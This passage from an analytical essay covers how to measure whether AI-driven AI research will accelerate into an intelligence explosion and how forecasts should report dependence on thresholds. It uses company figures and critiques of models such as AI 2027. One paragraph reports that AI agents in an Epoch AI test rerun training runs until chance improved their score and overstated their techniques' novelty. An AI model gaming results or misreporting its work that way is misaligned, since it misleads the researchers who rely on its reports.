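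One commenter on Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that it would produce much that machine-learning research doesn't already cover. He suggested studying the barriers to automating real research tasks, such as how much data AI needs to learn something and whether it can keep learning on the job. That would help show whether AI can ever do all the research, as the simple model assumes, but not how quickly ideas get harder to find once it does. Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that experimenters could interpret good data with the wrong model.

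As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial with randomised computing budgets. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes something like a natural experiment. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning with models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the lost computing power. This shows how easily a company can redirect chips from one model to another, but it is weak evidence about σ, because total computing power hardly changed and OpenAI published no matching figure for how much research got done.

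### Why a large speed-up can still fade

Companies have published much more about how far AI already helps their research. To connect such figures to a threshold, let s be the factor by which AI speeds up research, compared with the same people and chips without it. In the research equation, the percentage growth of software efficiency A is proportional to

sA^(−β)

This growth accelerates only if each doubling of A multiplies s by more than 2^β. That means s has to rise by more than 41 percent per doubling if β is 0.5, or by more than 24 percent if β is 0.315, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 median. The size of the speed-up alone therefore doesn't show which side of the threshold a company is on, since one whose research goes four times as fast thanks to AI could be about to slow down while one with a speed-up of 1.3 could be accelerating.

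Suppose s rises 31 percent, from 1.3 to 1.7, while software efficiency doubles. That is enough at the lower β but not at the higher one. If each measurement of s has a 10 percent error, the true rise could easily be 14 or 50 percent. Over four doublings, the same two errors would amount to less than 4 percent per doubling, but four doublings take about two and a half years if each takes 7.6 months. Starting a consistent series early is therefore more useful than measuring s very precisely today. The series also has to account for new chips, which let a company run more AI researchers even if its software stays the same.

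Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports one such level. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, which puts s below 2. This measurement becomes evidence about a threshold only when Anthropic, or someone with similar access, measures s again in the same way and reports how much Anthropic's software improved in between.

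### How much research AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the company's model, Claude, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale that Epoch AI devised.

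AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. In February, AI led less than 1 percent of the work. By August, it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

The index is closest to f, the share of tasks AI does, which sets the automation threshold in Davidson and colleagues' model of economic growth. The two differ because people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads, and because f weights tasks by their cost. The index doesn't measure r or σ.

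The rise from 1 to 26 percent may also make the change look more abrupt than it was. Suppose Claude counts as leading a task when people do less than 20 percent of the work, and people's share varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A fall in people's average share from about 32 to 23 percent would then raise the index from 1 to 26 percent. Real work may not follow this pattern, but any measure that counts tasks past a cut-off can jump when many tasks are just short of it.

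Another weakness is that Claude judges Claude. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, but a new version of the judge might be more lenient than the last. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like these.

A smaller Anthropic test comes closer to measuring research taste, which determines whether progress speeds up in the AI Futures Model. At difficult points in real projects, it compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. To use this increase in the model, one would need to know how much faster a project goes when 64 percent of the choices match instead of 51 percent.

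### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI has an AI system classify whether its coding agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models.

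These success rates are evidence of how fast task horizons grow, and they have the advantage over most benchmarks of coming from real work. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably hand over harder ones as the agents improve, which would make the success rate rise more slowly than ability. The September analysis could also overstate success, because it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and agents may well do worse on those. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

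The unevenness matters for any estimate of s. If a project's human time is split equally between the two kinds of work, and people redo whatever the agents fail at, then with success rates of 79 and 25 percent the project still needs 48 percent of the original human time. Even a 100 percent success rate on monitoring would only reduce this to 37.5 percent. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

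OpenAI's figures on how much its researchers use agents are more relevant to r. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so an estimate of r that counts only human staff now leaves out part of the research input. Nobody has measured what an agent's day is worth. If it is worth a tenth of a person's, and agents contributed almost nothing a year earlier, agents add 0.27 to that year's continuous growth rate of research labour. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, this lowers r from 0.96 to 0.89, unless software also improved faster. If an agent's day is worth as much as a person's, r falls to 0.68.

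The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that computing power had grown significantly, which makes the record less useful as evidence about σ.

### Whether AI can invent a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test that gave two AI agents a complete research project, which was to invent a technique for improving a model after its main training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark was a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes, published too late for either agent to have seen it. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

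GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training. At equal training times, and counting only the parts within the rules, it achieved 15 percent. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement. Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training and still fell short of its result, so evidently the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as in coming up with one.

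This is evidence about the assumption of full automation, on which the usual condition r > 1 depends, but not about r itself. Because the test covers only one research problem, it also can't show much about the rate of improvement, though Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes plans for a similar series. It gives agents the central question of a paper that isn't yet public, so they can't look up the answer.

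Both of Epoch AI's agents also exaggerated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups made old or useless techniques look new and effective. If researchers measure software progress partly by the improvements that agents report, false improvements could inflate the apparent output of research and bias future estimates of r upward.

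### Reporting generation times

Companies could also publish their generation times. For each system it uses in research, a company would report when design began, when the main training run started and ended, and when staff began using the system in their work. It would also report the computing power used and a capability score, so that outsiders could tell whether a shorter cycle reflected faster development or just a smaller improvement. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company can use a model internally long before selling it. Publishing these dates and figures would not reveal how the company built the system.

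The public record so far is very crude. Davidson and Houlden note that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's o3. If those steps were equally big, progress was no faster during the second, even though companies were using far more computing power. This comparison can't rule out much, because it covers only two steps and people judge their sizes by eye.

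Generation times would be the clearest evidence of whether cycles stop shrinking, but they are less useful for finding out early whether r is above 1. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where λ is set to 0.3 to allow for a fixed number of chips. If one doubling takes three months, the next is about three days shorter at r = 1.2 and about five days longer at r = 0.8, and nobody can measure software efficiency finely enough to detect either difference.

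After ten doublings, when software is a thousand times as efficient as at the start, the difference is obvious, because a doubling takes 2.1 months in the first case and 5 in the second. If full automation had made progress eight times as fast at the start, all ten doublings together would have taken between three and five months, and the evidence would arrive while the explosion was under way. A government that wants a warning has to rely on experiments and on trends from the period before full automation.

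### Observations that would change the odds

| What to measure | Acceleration becomes more likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| AI's speed-up of research, s, at several dates | s grows by more than a factor of 2^β per doubling of software efficiency | s grows by less, or only because the company bought chips |
| Speed of research with 100 times the AI labour on fixed chips | It rises fourfold or more | It rises by about half |
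| Savings discovered in small models | Most of the saving remains in large models | The saving shrinks as models grow |
| Training data that AI writes or selects | Models learn as much from it as from people's best data | They learn less |
| Research tasks without automatic scoring | Success rises as fast as on checkable tasks | Success stays flat |
| Generation time, for steps of similar size | It keeps shrinking | It reaches a minimum |

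A probability of 61 percent corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1, and 95 percent to odds of 19 to 1. An observation that is twice as likely if r is above 1 as if r is below 1 doubles the odds, raising the probability from 61 to 76 percent. Four such observations would raise it to 96 percent. Getting four such observations is far less demanding than collecting 36 times the present data, but they have to be independent, so they can't share the same weaknesses.

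The 2026 figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't meet that standard. Both rose because the same generation of models got better at the same kinds of work, so they count for little more than one observation. They are also about equally likely whether r is 0.9 or 1.1, because AI would take over more research as it improves either way.

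## How should a forecast report that it depends on a threshold?

The evidence doesn't yet show whether the returns to AI research exceed 1, so forecasters whose conclusions depend on the answer have to publish without knowing it. Economists, regulators and medical statisticians have faced similar problems for decades. Their methods show how much a conclusion depends on an uncertain input, though none is sufficient by itself for a forecast of AI takeoff.

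### Methods from other fields

In 1983, the economist Edward Leamer complained that his colleagues ran many regressions and published the ones they liked. His remedy, extreme-bounds analysis, starts by separating the explanatory variables that clearly belong in a regression from the doubtful ones. The analyst estimates the effect of interest with many combinations of the doubtful variables and reports the lowest and highest results. If that range includes zero, the finding is fragile. *ExtremeBounds*, a paper about software for the method, quotes Leamer's view that "a fragile inference is not worth taking seriously". In his own example, executions could appear to raise or lower the murder rate depending on the analyst's assumptions.

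Ho and Whitfill's company-based estimate of r, 0.96, is fragile by this test. If software efficiency doubles every 5 to 14 months and computing makes up 59 to 75 percent of research spending, r could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. But this range doesn't show which values are likely, and an implausible combination of inputs can set either end. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* argues that the method is itself arbitrary, in a way that exactly parallels the selective reporting Leamer wanted to stop. A fragile inference may also be well worth taking seriously if one of the two possible outcomes is an intelligence explosion.

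Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke doubt that sensitivity analysis did much to improve economics. They give most of the credit to better research design, such as natural experiments, according to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*. Their view supports the case for the experiments Ho and Whitfill want, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to publish before anyone runs them.

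Break-even analysis finds how large an unknown quantity would have to be to change a decision. American regulatory guidance recommends it for benefits that an agency can't value in money. Sunstein (2024) describes a rule to improve drivers' view behind their cars. The department defended the rule partly by citing benefits it couldn't quantify, such as easier parking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a rule costs $600 million a year and has measured benefits of $400 million. It is worthwhile if the unquantified benefits are worth at least $200 million a year. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents the method as an aid to political appointees, who still have to judge whether the unquantified benefits are large enough.

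Break-even analysis of AI forecasts shows that the threshold in a model's equations may not be the one that matters for a decision. In the simplified version of Davidson and Houlden's model, which has no limits to software and sets λ at 0.3, the break-even value of r depends on another unknown, how much automation speeds up software progress at first. If the initial speed-up is 8-fold, three years of AI progress fit into one year whenever r is above about 0.9. The break-even value rises to 1.2 if the initial speed-up is 4-fold and falls to 0.74 if it is 16-fold. Sunstein (2014) considers a harder case, in which estimates of both costs and benefits span a wide range and regulators may not know how likely any value is. Break-even analysis can't supply those probabilities.

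Medical statisticians use a similar method, tipping-point analysis, to deal with patients who leave a trial early. Suppose 80 of 200 patients on a placebo recover. Of 200 patients on the drug, 30 drop out and 95 of the other 170 recover. The statistician assumes that fewer and fewer of the 30 recovered, until the drug's advantage is no longer statistically significant. On a standard test, this happens when fewer than 5 of the 30 are assumed to have recovered. Doctors can then judge whether a rate that low is believable, given the 56 percent recovery rate among patients who finished the trial.

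This works because doctors know something about patients who drop out. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with an AI company that has 900 times its present research labour, and nobody has comparable experience of such a company.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once and calculates how much of the variation in the result comes from each, alone and in combination. It helps find the inputs most worth measuring, but its results depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. In the basic research equation, r accounts for all the variation in whether growth explodes if it ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, but seems not to matter if it ranges from 1.1 to 3.6, because growth then explodes in every run. Similarly, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that σ has a small effect, but its simulations include no values above 1, so the finding doesn't show what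 happens there. Variance is also unusable as a measure if some runs never reach the milestone, because the average date is then infinite.

Scenario discovery, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term planning, identifies the conditions that lead to an outcome of interest. An analyst runs a model thousands of times, marks the runs with that outcome, and uses an algorithm to find simple ranges of inputs that contain most of them. Planners don't have to agree on probabilities first. But simple ranges fit badly when the outcome depends on the ratio of two inputs. Suppose λ and β can each be anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and growth explodes whenever λ exceeds β, which is half the time. The rule "λ above 0.5 and β below 0.5" gives no false alarms but misses half of the explosions, while checking whether λ/β is above 1 catches them all.

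Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed sensitivity auditing for models that influence policy. Reviewers use a checklist to look for hidden assumptions, mathematics that serves mainly to impress, and inputs whose uncertainty the modellers have understated to get a definite answer. They also check whether the model addresses the right question. This is the only method here in which reviewers examine the modellers' motives as well as their numbers. But it relies on judgement, and two auditors may well disagree about whether an equation is there mainly to impress.

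### Why a single median misleads

AI forecasts often reach the public as a single median, the value the result is equally likely to fall above or below. Suppose takeoff lasts either one year or ten. The median is ten years if the chance of the one-year case is 49 percent, but one year if that chance is 51 percent. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within two percentage points, yet a change of that size can make the reported median ten times shorter.

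The average falls only slightly, from 5.6 to 5.4 years, but no takeoff in this example has either length. If takeoff turned out to be fast, a government that had planned for the average would be more than four years late.

Real forecasts have some spread around each case, so the median no longer jumps, but it can still mislead. Suppose the fast case is centred on one year and the slow case on ten, and each has about a two-thirds chance of falling within a factor of two of its centre. As the chance of the fast case rises from 49 to 51 percent, the median moves only from 3.4 to 3.0 years. But the median falls in the gap between the two cases, and takeoff has only a 15 percent chance of lasting between two and five years. A reader who takes the median for the most likely length will probably be wrong.

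Publishing more percentiles helps a little. Lifland pointed out that the 90th percentile for superintelligence in the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast was later than 2100, so many of its simulations contained no software explosion. Readers could tell from the percentiles that some runs were slow, but not which assumption made them slow.

### Two disputes over presentation

A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper thought it contained far more statistical detail than its evidence could support. Davidson and Houlden guessed that better data could make learning at least 3 and perhaps 300 times as efficient, and the commenter asked what ruled out 3,000 or 3 million. The commenter worried that busy readers would see a formal growth model and a simulation and conclude that researchers knew much more about the size of an intelligence explosion than they did.

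Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it approached each input from several directions. He pointed to the summary's caveats, including "garbage in, garbage out" and a description of the work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. An earlier draft had more caveats, but reviewers found them excessive. He agreed that he had probably understated the uncertainty about the limits of software. He also added warnings and deleted the word "exactly" from a sentence about the explosion's size.

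The critic is right that caveats of this kind do little good, because readers can't tell which numbers to distrust when a warning covers them all equally. Davidson is also right that writing a model down lets other people check it. Another reader added up the paper's guesses about how far learning could improve on the brain, and found that the top of the range was 14 powers of ten, not 12 as the paper stated. Davidson, who had already lowered the 12 to 10 for the simulation, tried 16 instead. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years rose from about 15 to about 25 percent. Readers can see from this that only the second of these headline results depends much on the guess.

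The argument over *AI 2027* was sharper. One critic pointed out technical faults in the timelines model and also objected that the assumptions that most affected its dates appeared only in appendices. He wanted published tests of how changing those assumptions affected the results. Lifland answered that more rigorous work would have taken much longer and would probably have led to similar conclusions about 2027. The critic thought the tests would have changed those conclusions.

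In another exchange, Lifland accepted that the timelines forecast should perhaps have stated prominently that it relied on the forecasters' choices of parameters as well as on trends. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because readers might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. He also noted that the forecast opened with a graph of three forecasts, one with a median of 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028. The graph showed how much the forecasters disagreed, but not which assumption would have to change to turn one date into another.

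### Eight things to report

If a forecast's conclusion might flip at a threshold, the forecaster should do eight things.

1. Name the threshold. Readers need to know which input has it, at what value, and what changes there. The forecaster should also give the break-even value for the practical question, which may differ from the threshold in the equations.

2. Give the probability of being on each side. Someone with better evidence about the input can then substitute another probability without rerunning the model.

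3. Give the results for each side separately. "One year or ten, with even odds" calls for different plans from "about three years".

4. Vary the formula as well as the numbers. If a model fixes σ at 1, trying every plausible r won't show what a lower σ would do. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* blames the disagreement among experts on flawed models as well as flawed data.

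5. Test the model against past data, and check the input with the threshold separately from the overall pace. When the authors of *AI 2027* graded their scenario, they found that events had moved about 65 percent as fast as predicted. A critic replied that, by their own estimate, AI's boost to AI research was at only 17 percent of the predicted level, and the rest of the scenario depends on that boost. Even a model that passes such a test may fail beyond the threshold, where there are no past data.

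6. Mark the guesses. Readers should be able to see whether each input comes from a measurement, a survey or the forecaster's judgement, because a simulation treats them all alike.

7. Separate the model's output from the author's adjustments. *AI 2027* included an "all things considered" forecast that allowed for politics and the economy, but titotal found no explanation of how the authors had made the adjustment. Lifland later did better with the AI Futures Model. He reported its takeoff probabilities alongside his own higher ones and gave his reasons for the difference.

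8. Log the changes. Lifland apologised in 2025 for revising the *AI 2027* timelines model without announcing it. The AI Futures Project now plans quarterly updates that give reasons for each move. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a date moved because of new evidence or because somebody reconsidered a guess.

### A worked example

The table applies these requirements to Davidson and Houlden's simulation. The main question is whether three years of AI progress will happen in the first year after AI takes over AI research.

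| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The break-even r for this question is about 0.9 if the initial speed-up is 8 |
| Probability of each side | 58 percent above 1, 42 percent below |
| Results for each side | Three years in one: 89 percent if r starts above 1, 17 percent if below. Ten years in one: about 31 percent if above, close to zero if below |
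| Another formula | With σ at 0.83 instead of 1, three years of progress take about twelve years instead of six months |
| Test against past data | Impossible for full automation, which hasn't happened. Researchers could test the research equation on earlier periods |
| Guesses | λ and the limits of software are mostly guesses. r starts from a measurement in computer vision, which judgement then changes several times. The initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five researchers |
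| Author's adjustments | The authors chose a median initial speed-up of 8, although most of their methods gave between 10 and 28 |
| Changes | New warnings about the limits, a corrected sum and a rerun with higher limits |

The 89 and 17 percent figures come from the simplified version of the model. Together they imply a 59 percent chance overall, close to the 57 percent in the full simulation. The full simulation gives an 18 percent chance of ten years of progress. Nearly all the runs that reach ten years must start with r above 1, so about 31 percent of the runs that start above 1 reach it. Readers who see only a headline of "about 60 percent" can't tell that three years of progress in one is very likely if r starts above the threshold and unlikely if it starts below.

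The entry for another formula is the most worrying. Davidson and Houlden call their choice of σ = 1 an important assumption. Its effect is clear if automation multiplies research labour by 900 while the stock of chips stays fixed. In this example, labour and computing power have equal weights, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25. These values of λ and β correspond to their median r of 1.2 once λ is halved for fixed chips. With σ at 1, software progress starts out 7.7 times as fast as before and keeps accelerating. With σ at 0.83, it starts out 4 times as fast but then slows, because extra labour adds less and less while ideas keep getting harder to find. In that case, the first year brings only a little more than one year's worth of progress.

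A σ of 0.83 is at the lower end of the range Davidson considers most likely. If better software also let experiments use less compute, the slowdown would be milder or might not happen. But the 58 percent chance that r exceeds 1 indicates how fast takeoff would be only if σ is close to 1 or experiments do come to need less compute, so a full report would also give the probability that at least one of these conditions holds.

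The adjustment to the initial speed-up has the opposite effect. Davidson and Houlden's simple growth model gave 15, but they chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI may already have found the easiest improvements by then. In the simplified version, using a median of 15 with the same spread raises the overall chance of three years of progress in one year from 59 to 70 percent.

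### Objections to the standard

Small teams can fairly object that all this takes time. An AI Futures Project update in 2026 came out late partly because the team needed time to implement and document changes to its model. But some of the most useful checks take almost no extra work. A forecaster can give separate results for each side of the threshold by sorting simulations that have already run. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2014) proposes a measure of how estimates depend on the data behind them, which takes almost no computation even for complex models. The measure is local, so it shows the effect of small changes and can miss a threshold further away. Trying other formulas takes more work, and a team that doesn't have time for it could at least list the alternatives it didn't try.

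Extra results also give a forecaster more to choose from. If Davidson and Houlden had used a range for r of 0.8 to 3.6 instead of 0.4 to 3.6, the chance that r exceeds 1 would have been 85 percent instead of 58 percent. Critics found the same weakness in extreme-bounds analysis, and no reporting standard can remove it. Publishing the range at least lets a critic redo the calculation with a different one. Choosing the ranges and formulas before running the model, or letting a critic choose them, would be better still.

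Leamer required the range of assumptions to be wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions to be narrow enough to be useful. Forecasts of AI takeoff speed can rarely meet both conditions at present. When they can't, the forecaster should report that the credible range of assumptions gives no useful answer, rather than narrow that range to get one.

Other people worry that qualifications will obscure an urgent message. One reader of titotal's critique asked whether the rigour of *AI 2027* mattered when human survival was at stake, and welcomed almost any alarm that spread widely. Even people who share that fear should be wary of this argument, because readers who learn that a frightening date rested on an unstated guess may ignore the next warning.

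A forecast can state its dependence on a threshold in one sentence and put the other details in a table. For example, Davidson and Houlden's result could be reported as: "Three years of progress in one year is likely if software advances speed up further software research enough for progress to accelerate, and unlikely if they don't; the evidence only slightly favours the first case."

### The same standard for sceptics

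Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast, based on American private business, puts the feedback measure Φ at 0.95, just below its threshold of 1. That estimate alone doesn't show how likely Φ is to be above or below 1. The simplified Φ crosses the threshold at a σ of 0.32, so if σ were equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the simplified Φ would have a 45 percent chance of being above the threshold.

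The separate results would reassure most readers, because crossing the threshold changes little before 2075. The choice of historical pattern matters far more. Jones and Tonetti deserve credit for also publishing the much faster case based on the computer industry, but readers need to know how likely each case is. Readers should also be told that the past rate of automation comes from ChatGPT's judgements about tasks.

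*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes a sceptical argument about AI research itself. Amdahl's law generalises Thorstad's point about one slow step. If a share x of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes instantaneous, the whole job gets done at most 1/x times as fast. The limit disappears only when x is zero, but a more useful threshold here is the break-even value of x, above which a given speed-up is impossible. Making three years of AI progress in one year through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as before, which is impossible if x is above about 17 percent. Making ten years of progress requires software to improve 20 times as fast, which is impossible if x is above 5 percent.

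A sceptic who thinks 10 percent of AI research can't go any faster has a good argument against getting ten years of progress in one year, but not against getting three. The sceptic should also report where the 10 percent comes from and whether it will last. In the example based on the success rates of OpenAI's agents, the share that couldn't go faster (x) was 48 percent, so the work could go at most about twice as fast. How long that limit lasts depends on how quickly the agents improve at complex coding, which can't be predicted from Amdahl's law.
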